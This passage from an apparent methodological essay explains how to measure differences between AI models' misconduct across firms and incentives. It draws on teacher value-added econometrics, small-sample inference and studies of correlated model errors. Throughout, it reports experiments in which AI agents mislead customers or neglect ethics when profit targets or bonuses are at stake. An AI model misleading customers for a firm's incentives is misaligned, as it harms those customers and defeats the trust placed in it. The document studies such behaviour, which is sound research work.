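A consultancy that tested the two models as single agents would have seen little reason to upgrade, although the upgrade made a large difference in teams. For news recommendations, the same test would have given the right answer about whether to upgrade. Whether model and organisation interact therefore depends on the task. These are successive models from one developer, so the table does not show how rival developers' models would compare. Coding agents also gained different amounts from the same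 model upgrade, which suggests that a scaffold can change the gap between models.

Teams scored lower on ethics than single agents did for some models, but not all. With GPT-4.1, teams and single agents scored about equally low, and the single agents' low scores left little room for teams to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format emails correctly, so their teams did not function properly.

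In another test, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting organisations that varied in hierarchy, size, roles and lines of communication. These features affected the scores less than the agents' instructions did, and their effect was small. Organisations in which fewer agents were told to ignore ethics scored higher on ethics and lower on business goals. This variation in instructions is the closest the study comes to varying an incentive, since its comparison of single agents with teams changed how the work was divided but kept the business goal the same.

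Comparisons between models can also change with the subject matter. Weller and Barkett scored how closely each model's weighting of the facts in a case matched the weighting in an organisation's past decisions. A score of 1 means the two sets of weights follow the same pattern, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they tend to conflict. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored 0.84, while the other three models scored between −0.21 and 0.06. In German credit cases, all five scored between −0.25 and 0.06, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from fourth place to first by a small margin. Neither part of the study varied an incentive, but the change in ranking is another reason to compare models task by task.

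### How much belongs to the combination?

The table divides the variation in each experiment that gives a figure for every combination. The calculations use the published averages and weight every cell equally. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Experiment | Models | What else varied | Model | Other factor | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So and Imas, later experiment | 4 | Who receives the bonus | 41% | 56% | 3% |
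| Malenfant, near the threshold | 3 | Private gain from investigating | 11% | 73% | 16% |
| Malenfant, whole game | 4 | Cost of zero or 0.40 | 10% | 79% | 12% |
| Shen and colleagues, consulting | 2 | Single agent or team | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Shen and colleagues, news | 2 | Single agent or team | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Shen and colleagues, sepsis | 2 | Single agent or team | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| Weller and Barkett | 5 | Court or credit cases | 43% | 21% | 35% |

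The combination of model and incentive accounts for between zero and about a third of the variation. These shares depend on the range that the researchers chose, so they are not fixed properties of AI models. Malenfant's incentives fell on both sides of a predicted switch, which made the incentive's share large. If he had raised the cost only from 0.01 to 0.02, most of the variation would probably have been between models. Weller and Barkett chose their five models to cover a wide range of scores in the court cases, which increased the share for models and probably for the combination too.

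Sampling error also counts as variation in these calculations, and much of it ends up in the share attributed to the combination of model and incentive. A field study with thousands of contacts per cell would have less sampling error. It would also cover incentives that real firms use, which may vary less than those in the laboratory.

### Why complex work may widen the gaps

Economic theory gives one reason to expect managers to differ more in some firms than in others. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) models managers who have limited attention. In a simple business, a manager who knows marketing better than finance can make up for the weakness by spending extra time on finance. In a complex business, there isn't enough time for both, so the manager concentrates on marketing, where each hour achieves more, while a colleague with a finance background concentrates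 on finance. A small difference in expertise then becomes a large difference in how the two run the firm.

According to this theory, a firm's complexity amplifies its managers' effects. A manager's constant estimated at simple firms would therefore understate how much the same person would matter at a complex one. Regressions that pool the two kinds of firm would produce an estimate somewhere in between.

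The theory concerns people, and AI models may not distribute their effort in the same way, but some experimental results are consistent with the theory. In So's experiment, every model raised the alarm about an obvious fire hazard with or without a profit target, and differences appeared only in ambiguous cases. In a small follow-up with ten runs per combination, giving o4-mini more room to reason reduced its response to the profit target from about 20 points to 3. However, ambiguity is not the same as complexity, and ten runs are too few to establish much.

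At the streaming company, the auditor could test this by comparing models X and Y on simple cancellations and on disputes involving several contracts. If firms have the same targets and the gap between the models is still wider in the disputes, complexity may be the reason. The auditor could then mistake the effect of complicated products for the effect of strong incentives if the regression omits the type of case.

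### Estimating gaps that vary

The simplest way to allow for interactions is to give each model its own response to the incentive:

y_jmkt = φ_j + μ_m + β_m I_jkt + δC_jmkt + ε_jmkt

The equation is the same as the earlier one, except that β now has a subscript for the model. Suppose each extra dollar of bonus per saved cancellation adds 4 misled customers per thousand under model X and 1 under model Y. If X misleads 2 more customers per thousand than Y with no bonus, the gap at a $5 bonus is 2 + 5 × (4 − 1) = 17 per thousand. The difference between the model constants is now only the gap at a bonus of zero. With the same data, a researcher who measured bonuses as dollars above or below $5 would find that the constants differ by 17 instead of 2, so the constants can't be interpreted without the slopes.

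Data from a firm that runs both models help estimate the difference between the slopes even if the firm's bonus never changes. If the gap between the models is 2 per thousand at firms that pay no bonus and 17 per thousand at firms that pay $5, the slopes appear to differ by 3 per thousand for each dollar. But something else about firms that pay bonuses could widen the gap, so changes in the bonus within a firm provide better evidence.

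A straight line may also be the wrong shape. In Malenfant's game, the gap between Opus and Nemotron rose from 15 points to 97 and then vanished, which no straight line could describe. With enough data, the researcher can instead estimate a separate gap for each band of incentives, such as no bonus, up to $2 and above $2.

Often the researcher doesn't know which features of a firm change the gap between models. Estimating a separate rate for every model at every firm would avoid this problem, but 3,000 firms and eight models make 24,000 combinations, most of which never occur. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2019), in *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, addressed a similar problem for wages by sorting firms into classes with similar distributions of earnings. They then used workers who moved between classes to estimate what each type of worker earned in each class.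 Ten classes of firms and eight models would require only 80 rates. Grouping firms also reduces limited-mobility bias, because many more switches connect two classes than connect two individual firms.

For AI models, a researcher who groups firms by their overall misleading rates may put firms that use X in a different class simply because X misleads more. Grouping firms by their targets and instructions, or by their rates under a model they have all used, would be safer. Even then, the gap between X and its rivals may differ considerably among firms in the same class, and the method estimates only the average gap.

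Crippa (2025) studied a more compact approach for two-sided interactions of this kind. Its simplest version, the Tukey model, adds a single number, c, to the additive equation:

rate = a_m + b_j + c × a_m × b_j

Here a_m is the model's effect and b_j is the firm's. If c is zero, the equation is additive. Otherwise, the gap between two models changes linearly with the firm's general level of misconduct. In the first example, Y's rate is 3% at firm B and 4% at firm A, and the gap between X and Y grows from 1 point to 8. For a firm C where Y misleads in 3.5% of contacts, the Tukey model predicts a gap of 4.5 points, so X should mislead in 8%. If X's actual rate there is 5%, one number is not enough to describe how the gap varies across firms.

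To estimate c, the researcher needs closed loops in the data, such as two firms that have both run the same two models. The earlier chain of three firms and four models has no such loop, so the researcher cannot use it to detect an interaction. More flexible versions need many more overlaps between firms and models, the trade-off Crippa examined. The Tukey model also requires all gaps to widen or narrow in the same proportion. If X's lead over Y doubles at a firm, Y's lead over Z must double there too. That is unlikely if some models respond strongly to a bonus while others do not respond to it.

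### When one average is still useful

An additive estimate can be a good summary when the question concerns many firms together. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many more customers would be misled if every firm used X instead of Y. If a fifth of all contacts happen at firms like A, where the gap is 8 points, and the rest at firms like B, where it is 1 point, the answer is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 more per hundred contacts. The gap can differ between firms, as long as the average weights each kind of firm by its share of contacts.

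An ordinary regression does not do this automatically. When it includes a constant for each firm and month, it gives most weight to firms that divide their work evenly between the models:

weight = number of contacts × share handled by X × share handled by Y

Suppose firms A and B each have 1,000 contacts a month. A splits them equally between models X and Y, while B gives 950 to X and 50 to Y. The regression gives A a weight of 250 and B a weight of 47.5, so it estimates a gap of about 6.9 points, although the average across the two firms' contacts is 4.5. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the gap at each firm and then averaging the gaps with weights suited to the question.

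The average gap between models X and Y is useful to a firm choosing between them if the gaps at firms with similar incentives are close to that average. If X is worse than Y everywhere, the firm can still use the average to decide which model to prefer, but not to estimate how much it would gain. But if X misleads in 4 more contacts per hundred than Y at half the firms and 4 fewer at the rest, the average gap is zero even though the choice matters to every firm. The researcher should therefore publish the gap under each main type of incentive alongside the average, with a confidence interval for each.

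## Can model effects measured in some firms predict conduct in others?

A firm that plans to replace model X with model Y usually has no record of Y working under the firm's targets, so it has to rely on the gap between the models at other firms. If that gap comes from the models, it should predict what happens after the switch. Education economists have used this kind of test since 2008 to study value added, a teacher's estimated contribution to pupils' test scores. Principals do not assign pupils to teachers at random, so a teacher with good results may simply have had good pupils.

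### Swapping class lists in Los Angeles

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, estimated teachers' value added from four years of ordinary school records, then ran an experiment to check the estimates. It covered 78 pairs of classes, each pair in the same grade at the same school. The principal drew up two class lists and agreed to be equally satisfied whichever teacher got which list. The school district then decided at random whether to swap them. At the end of the year, Kane and Staiger compared the two classes:

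difference in average scores = λ × difference in estimated value added + error

The forecast coefficient, λ, is 1 if a predicted difference of one point goes with an actual difference of one point on average. Estimates with this property are called forecast-unbiased. The table gives λ for three ways of estimating value added, with standard errors in brackets.

| How value added was estimated | Maths | English |
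|---|---|---|
| Average scores, with no adjustment | 0.51 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.16) |
| Adjusted for earlier scores and for the characteristics of pupils and classmates | 0.85 (0.18) | 0.99 (0.28) |
| A separate constant for each pupil | 1.86 (0.47) | 2.14 (0.64) |

Unadjusted averages made teachers look about twice as different as they were, while adding a constant for each pupil understated the real differences by about half. Pupil constants assume that schools sort pupils only by lasting traits, so the method goes wrong if schools also respond to last year's results. A study of AI models that uses firm constants could go wrong in the same way if firms switch models in response to a bad month.

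The adjusted estimates did best, but the experiment was small. The 95% confidence interval for maths runs from about 0.5 to 1.2, so the estimates could still be heavily biased. About 15% of pupils had a different teacher by the time of the test, which would make λ slightly less than 1 even if the estimates were perfect.

The forecasts also applied only to the end of the same year. A year later, about half of the advantage in maths had disappeared. A study of AI models should likewise decide in advance how long after a switch it will measure conduct.

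Both teachers in a pair worked at the same school, so the experiment tested whether the way schools sort pupils had distorted the estimates. It did not test whether a teacher would do equally well at a different school, which is closer to what a firm choosing an AI model needs to know.

### Why raw estimates predict too much

Kane and Staiger did not use teachers' raw results as forecasts. A teacher with unusually good results has probably had some good luck, which won't recur, so they moved each estimate towards the average. This is called shrinkage. For AI models, the formula is:

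forecast = raw effect × variance of model effects ÷ (variance of model effects + noise variance ÷ number of firms)

Suppose models' true effects on the misleading rate have a variance of 4, so a typical model is about 2 points from the average. The estimate from any one firm contains noise with a variance of 36, or a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging over 12 firms cuts the noise variance to 3. If a model's raw effect is 3.5 points above average, its forecast effect in another firm is 3.5 × 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 2.0 points above average. The same raw effect would give a forecast of about 0.9 points if it were measured in three firms, and 3.2 points if it were measured in 100.

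Without shrinkage, the test would wrongly suggest bias. In the 12-firm example, the raw effects have a variance of 7, of which only 4 reflects real differences. Regressing actual changes on predictions from these raw effects would give a coefficient of about 0.57, even if chance were the only source of error in them. The carry-over of 0.40 that Bertrand and Schoar found for executives' borrowing has this problem, because they compared raw averages.

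Kane and Staiger measured how closely a teacher's results in one year matched that teacher's results in the next, to separate real differences between teachers from luck. For AI models, a researcher can randomly divide the firms into two groups, estimate every model's effect in each group, and use the covariance between the two sets of estimates to estimate the variance of model effects.

Reading more transcripts at the same firms removes only part of the noise. In Los Angeles, disturbances that affected a whole class for one year had a standard deviation of 0.18 in maths, not far below the 0.23 for teacher effects. Kane and Staiger give the example of a dog barking on the day of the test. At a firm, the disturbance might be a confusing price change or an unusually bad fit between the model and the firm's instructions.

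A poor match between a model and a firm may last, which makes the forecast for a single firm much less certain than the forecast for the average firm. In the 12-firm example, the model's average effect is 2.0 points, give or take 1.3. But if all the noise comes from lasting differences in the model's behavior between firms, its effect at a new firm could easily be 6 points above or below the forecast.

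### Following changes of staff

In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) ran a much larger test without an experiment. They used records of about 2.5 million children in one city to see how average scores changed when teachers arrived or left. Suppose a grade has three classes of equal size, and one teacher leaves. If the replacement's estimated value added is 0.3 higher, the grade's average score should rise by 0.1.

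The study compared whole grades so that it would not matter which pupils the principal gave to the new teacher. Its value-added estimates left out the two years being compared, because a class that happened to score well in one of those years would otherwise have raised both the prediction and the outcome.

The coefficient, λ, was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033. Chetty and colleagues define forecast bias as 1 − λ, so they estimated it at 2.6%, and the confidence interval ruled out anything above 9.1%. The result depended heavily on adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, and without that adjustment the bias rose to 45%. In a study of AI models, comparing each firm with itself serves a similar purpose to that adjustment.

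This test is also weaker evidence about new workplaces than it seems, because it mostly measured whether a teacher's results carried over to a different grade in the same school. In a typical year, 30% of teachers changed grade within their school, while only 6% moved to another school in the district. Chetty and colleagues report that Kane, Staiger and Bacher-Hicks found no forecast bias with the same method in Los Angeles. The title of the Los Angeles paper refers to teachers who moved between schools.

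### Rothstein's objections

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, had already questioned the estimates in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2008; published in a journal in 2010). He found that schools grouped pupils partly by their earlier progress, even among pupils with the same score the year before. Adjusting for this progress barely changed the estimates, but if schools also sorted pupils by unrecorded traits, no adjustment could remove the bias.

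Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the staff-change test in North Carolina and got a coefficient of 1.03, close to the original result. But when he replaced pupils' current scores with those from the previous year, the coefficient was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. New teachers cannot have changed the previous year's scores, so this coefficient should have been zero. Rothstein concluded that changes of staff coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were.

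Rothstein attributed much of the problem to missing teachers. Chetty and colleagues had dropped the classes of teachers who had taught too briefly for the researchers to estimate their value added from other years. This brought back some of the sorting that comparing whole grades was meant to remove. When Rothstein restored those classes, treated their teachers as average, and adjusted for pupils' preparation, he got coefficients of around 0.85.

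Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* that Rothstein's placebo test would fail even if their design was sound. Value added is calculated from earlier test scores, so the same chance fluctuation in scores can appear on both sides of the regression. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the coefficient on earlier scores fell from 0.171 to 0.052 and was no longer significant. They also argued that treating teachers with missing data as average adds error, which lowers λ. In grades with no such teachers, their original study had found a λ of 0.99.

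The two sides never agreed on the method, but their estimates are close. According to Chetty and colleagues, every estimate implied that at least 86% of the predicted differences between teachers were real. Whether the figure is 86% or 96% matters little when forecasting the average result of many changes.

Both problems can arise with AI models. Suppose a firm moves some of its work to a model too new to have a record at other firms. Dropping the contacts that model handles lets the firm's choice of which cases to give it distort the result, and treating the model as average adds error. It is safer to test the forecasts first at firms where every model has a record elsewhere. Leaving the firm's own history out of the estimates also removes most of the overlap that Chetty and colleagues described.

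### How to run the test on AI models

The test needs a prediction that owes nothing to the firm it is about:

1. Set aside one firm, along with any others that share its owner or its supplier of agents. Estimate the model effects from the remaining firms, using only data from before the switch.
2. Shrink the estimates and subtract the old model's forecast from the new one's. If the forecast is +2 points for X and −1 for Y, replacing X with Y should lower the misleading rate by 3 points. If the firm moves only 40% of its contacts, the predicted fall is 1.2 points.
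3. Record the prediction and wait for a switch that was not a response to the agent's conduct.
4. Measure the change across all the firm's contacts of that type, including those that stay with the old model. Subtract the change at similar firms that did not switch.
5. Do the same for every firm that switches, then fit the equation: actual change = a + λ × predicted change + error.
6. As a placebo test, repeat the regression with the change in each firm's rate before it switched. Here λ should be close to zero.

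The constant a captures any effect common to all switches, such as the effect of managers reviewing the agent's instructions. The researcher needs switches with different predicted changes to separate a from λ, preferably including both increases and decreases.

If λ is 1, the average fall is 3 points among firms with a predicted fall of 3 points, apart from any change common to all switches. The estimates are then a fair guide to the average change at similar firms.

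If λ is 0.5, the average fall is 1.5 points, half the forecast. The original estimates may have included some of the habits of the firms that used each model, or the researcher may have shrunk them too little. Alternatively, the models may differ less at the firms that switched. Halving the forecasts would make them right on average for those firms, but would not show which explanation is correct.

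If λ is zero, the estimates are no use for predicting what a switch will do. The apparent model effects may have come from badly timed switches, or firms may adjust their instructions until each new model behaves like the last one. But an imprecise zero means little, so the number of switches matters. If actual changes differ from the predictions by about 6 points, and the predictions themselves vary by about 2:

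standard error of λ = 6 ÷ (2 × √number of switches)

With 36 switches, the standard error is 0.5, and the test can barely distinguish 1 from zero. Distinguishing 1 from 0.5 takes about 144 switches, and more if many of them involve the same two models, because those switches share any error in the forecast.

### How a coefficient of 1 can hide errors

Even if forecasts are right on average, they can be consistently wrong about particular models. In this invented example, all the effects are in percentage points relative to the average model:

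| Model | Forecast effect | True effect | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Q | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| R | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| S | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A regression of the true effects on the forecasts gives a coefficient of exactly 1. Yet a firm choosing between P and Q would think them equally honest, although Q misleads in 2 more contacts per hundred. The regression misses this because the errors are unrelated to the forecasts. In general, if each forecast is the true effect plus a lasting error, λ equals 1 whenever:

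variance of errors + covariance of errors with true effects = 0

So the errors must make good models look worse than they are or bad ones look better. Chetty and colleagues regard an exact balance as an unlikely coincidence, but a partial balance is plausible for AI. If firms supervise an agent more closely when they know its model tends to mislead, the worst models will look better than they are.

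Schools provide some evidence of such a pattern. Rothstein cites an estimate by Horváth that errors and true effects had a correlation of −0.3 among North Carolina teachers. Rothstein's results imply that the variance of the errors is 10% to 20% of the variance of teachers' true effects if the correlation is zero, and nearly 35% if it is −0.3. Chetty and colleagues agree that their test cannot measure errors for individual teachers, and say that researchers should estimate them directly.

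Lotteries allow a more direct test. *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) used admissions lotteries in Boston to check whether schools' estimated value added predicted outcomes for pupils randomly offered places. Rothstein reports a forecast coefficient of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.08, which is not significantly different from 1. But a sharper test for errors at individual schools did find bias.

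The biased estimates were still useful. In simulations using the Boston data, Angrist and colleagues found that decisions based on ordinary value-added estimates adjusted for earlier scores would probably raise achievement substantially. Combining these estimates with the lottery results reduced the errors further. A study of AI could similarly combine records from thousands of firms with random assignment at a few.

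Schools with enough places for everyone hold no lottery. *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for dealing with this problem. One method adjusts for each pupil's probability of assignment to a school. The same idea would work for a firm whose router randomly sends 30% of angry customers and 10% of calm ones to model Y. The researcher can compare the models separately for angry and calm customers, then average the results.

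For ordinary switches, the simplest check is to average the forecast errors separately for each pair of models. In the example, the predicted change for firms that replace Q with P is zero, but the actual change is a fall of 2 points. The researcher should also estimate λ separately for firms with different incentives, because forecasts that are right on average may be too small where firms reward retention and too large elsewhere.

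### Can tests before release forecast conduct afterwards?

Developers test models before release, often on simulated cases. To check how well the test results predict conduct in firms, a researcher can compare the gap between two models in the test with the change in conduct when firms switch from one to the other. Suppose model X misleads in 30% of simulated cancellations and model Y in 10%, a gap of 20 points. If the rate of misleading falls by 3 points in firms that replace X with Y, the coefficient is the actual change divided by the predicted change, or 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

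A test with a low coefficient can still be useful, because deliberately difficult cases should exaggerate the gaps. If the coefficient is also about 0.15 for other pairs of models, a firm can multiply any new gap by 0.15. But the researcher has to calculate the coefficient from some models and check it on others because, as Chetty and colleagues point out, anyone can make forecasts look unbiased by rescaling them after seeing the results.

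Published experiments allow a rough version of this check between laboratory settings. So and Imas measured how much four models increased a recommended budget cut when a bonus was at stake for either the model's supervisor or another executive. Using each model's response to the other executive's bonus to predict its response to its supervisor's bonus gives a coefficient of 0.68. With four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.7, so the data are consistent with anything from no carry-over to complete carry-over. Predicting in the other direction gives 1.2, because the models differed more when the bonus went to the other executive.

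Forecasts can also fail when the way agents work changes. In Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, tests of single agents would not have predicted how far Claude Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 on ethics when agents worked in teams.

Both sides of these comparisons use simulated work, so they do not show how well a laboratory test predicts conduct with real customers. To find out, a developer could record, before releasing a model, a prediction of how often it will mislead customers at each of several clients, then have the same grader score a random sample of the clients' transcripts after release. The predictions should cover clients with different targets, since a test that is accurate for firms that do not reward retention may be inaccurate for firms that do.

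## How much can a handful of similar models show?

Researchers can test one particular model more precisely by adding firms. But a regulator may instead want to know, for example, whether models trained one way mislead customers more often than models trained another way. Adding firms barely helps answer that question, because the evidence depends on the number of independent models, which is small.

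### Thousands of firms, six models

Suppose a study covers 3,000 firms and six models. The developers of three models trained them mainly on users' ratings of their answers, and the developers of the other three relied mainly on a written set of principles. These invented model effects count the extra misleading contacts per hundred, compared with the best model:

| Training | Model effects | Average |
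|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 5, 4 and 3 | 4 |
| Written principles | 2, 1 and 0 | 1 |

With so many firms, each effect might have a standard error of 0.1. Unless badly timed switches have biased the estimates, the researcher can be almost certain that the first model misleads more than the last. The researcher can be just as sure of the 3-point difference between the averages, as a description of these six models.

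The result is much weaker evidence about training methods. Models with the same training still differ by a point or two, presumably because their developers made other choices differently. Those choices could by chance have favoured the three models trained on principles.

A regression that treats every firm's record as independent evidence about training will therefore overstate its precision. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives a formula for the error. If each model has M records and any two records of the same model have a correlation of ρ, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the reported variance. With 500 records per model and a correlation of only 0.05, the true variance is about 26 times the reported one, and the true standard error is about five times the reported one.

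Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, compared 18 language models from six developers on traits such as flattery and overconfidence. He treated the models as the developers' actual line-ups and did not generalise to untested models. He also warned that his p-values were too low, because the hundreds of answers per developer came from only three or four models. By contrast, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) treats models from seven providers as draws from a wider population of possible models, which allows a broader conclusion but bases it on only seven draws.

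### Twenty ways to split six models

A permutation test shows how little six models can establish. If the training method makes no difference, any three of the six could equally well have been the ones trained on users' ratings, and there are 20 ways to choose those three. For each choice, the researcher calculates the difference between the two groups' averages, then counts how many of these differences are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

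In the example, the real split gives the largest possible difference, and only the same split with the two groups swapped matches it. The p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10, the lowest any result could give, so a difference of 30 points would be no more significant than a difference of 3.

With four models of each kind, there are 70 possible splits, and the most extreme gives the lowest possible p-value, 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03. The next most extreme gives 4 ÷ 70, or about 0.06. With five of each kind, the minimum falls below 0.01. The minimum is higher when the groups are uneven. If only one of eight models had the new training, there would be eight ways to choose it and the p-value could not fall below 0.125.

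The test also assumes that every split was equally likely. If one developer made all three models trained on ratings and another made all three trained on principles, the study compares two developers. Their models could differ because of anything else the developers do differently, and reshuffling the six models can't rule that out.

### Other methods for small numbers

Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, propose two-step methods for data with few groups and a variable of interest that doesn't vary within groups. For AI models, the researcher would first estimate each model's effect from all the firms' records, then compare the two kinds of training using one number per model. In the example, the second step has six observations and gives a difference of 3 points, with a standard error of 0.82 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.7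 to 5.3.

The p-value is about 0.02, well below the permutation test's minimum. The extra certainty comes from assuming that model effects follow a normal distribution with the same spread under both kinds of training. Six models are too few to check that assumption. A researcher asking about training methods should report both the two-step interval and the permutation result, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

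The wild cluster bootstrap is another common choice. A cluster is a group of observations that may resemble one another, such as all the records of one model. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the regression as if training had no effect, and keep the unexplained remainders.
2. Toss a coin for each model and, on tails, reverse the sign of all its remainders.
3. Add the remainders back to the predictions, rerun the full regression and record the test statistic.
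4. Repeat this many times and count how often the statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including this method in most analyses of clustered data. But it fails when only one model has the new training. In the first step, that model's remainders absorb the whole effect of training, so the artificial results are about as extreme as the real one and the test almost never detects an effect. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few clusters, the method seems to require that explanatory variables be distributed similarly in every cluster. Training cannot meet this condition because it is the same in all of a model's records. The method is better suited to studying bonuses when, for example, a dozen suppliers run the agents and each serves firms both with and without a bonus.

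A different problem arises when only a few firms switch models. *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (Conley and Taber, 2005) develops a method for such cases and applies it to college scholarship programmes. Suppose one firm replaces model X with model Y and its misleading rate falls by 3 points relative to 200 similar firms that keep X. Adding more comparison firms cannot remove the switching firm's own random variation from that estimate, but the comparison firms do show how large such variation usually is. If the changes at 7 of the 200 also differed from the group's average change by at least 3 points, the p-value is about 0.04. The method is unreliable if the firm that switched is much smaller than the others, because its rate will fluctuate more than theirs.

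It could also test whether one developer's new training method changed its model, if the study also followed dozens of other models whose training stayed the same. Comparing X with Y across thousands of firms is simpler and requires none of these methods. Standard errors clustered by firm are enough, unless many of the firms share an owner or supplier.

### What eight similar models are worth

All these methods require clusters to be independent of one another, and AI models may not be. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the current generation of models misleads customers under a given incentive, and averages the rates of eight models. If 60% of the variance in models' rates comes from ingredients they all share, such as the same training data, any two models have a correlation of 0.6. For n models with correlation ρ:

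effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Eight models then count as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

A shared ingredient raises or lowers all eight rates together, so we cannot detect this problem from the rates alone. If the rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the usual formula gives their average a standard error of 0.35 points. If the correlation between them is 0.6, the correct standard error is about 1.3 points.

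Comparisons between models are less vulnerable, because whatever all the models share cancels out. With n models trained each way, and σ² as the variance of a model's effect:

variance of the difference = (2σ² ÷ n) × [1 + (n − 1) × correlation within a method − n × correlation between methods]

With four independent models of each kind, the difference between the two kinds' averages has a variance of 0.5σ², where σ² is the variance for a single model. If every pair of models has a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls to 0.2σ², so similarity shared by all the models makes the comparison more precise. But if models have a correlation of 0.6 with others trained the same way and none with the rest, the variance rises to 1.4σ². This could easily happen if each developer trains all its models by one method.

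### How similar are current models?

Most of the evidence concerns mistakes on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

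Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A study that treated these two as independent would probably be counting one model twice.

Two accurate models will often both be right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, a common measure of similarity is:

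(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and use the probabilities models give each answer. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

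Other researchers have applied the effective-number formula to panels of models that judge the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models from seven families on how sentences relate to each other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better.

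| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Buying models from several developers did not always provide more variety. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers were about as similar to one another as three Gemini models were. Leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07.

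Some of this similarity may come from the questions. If every model fails the hard questions and passes the easy ones, their errors will be correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

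However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. The researchers demonstrated this by training 40 similar programs to predict people's incomes. The programs seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity showed only when the researchers added other kinds of program. They could not tell whether the leaderboard models were independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity. Firm constants hide a tendency shared by all models in much the same way.

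Two of the panel studies measured difficulty from other sources. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators and found that it explained little of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of the small open models. The correlation among leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. These checks make difficulty a less likely explanation, though a question can be hard for leading models without being hard for people or weaker models. Mistakes in the answer key may also contribute to the correlation, because accurate models would all seem to fail the same mislabelled questions.

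A similar dispute concerns creative writing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that an earlier study exaggerated how alike models' answers are by comparing them with answers to unrelated prompts. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison.

### Similar mistakes, different conduct

Even a high correlation between models' errors would not justify the 0.6 in the earlier calculation, because it shows whether models get the same questions wrong, not how often each model misbehaves overall, which is what a model effect measures. For example, two models could mislead the same kinds of customer, but one could do so four times as often.

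Tests of conduct show wide differences between models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 economic games. The models performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in games where they could cooperate with or exploit the other player, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

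The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four largest models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, so for this purpose they were close to a single observation. But models from the same developer did not always behave alike. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Comparisons between large and small models are less reliable because most of the large ones played only against fixed strategies, while the small ones also played against each other.

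Bosnjakovic's results allow a rough estimate of how much a developer's models have in common. The spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the typical spread among one developer's models, depending on the trait. With three models per developer, this implies a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.8 between models from the same developer. Three such models provide as much information as 1.2 to 1.9 independent ones. With only five or six developers, the estimate is very uncertain.

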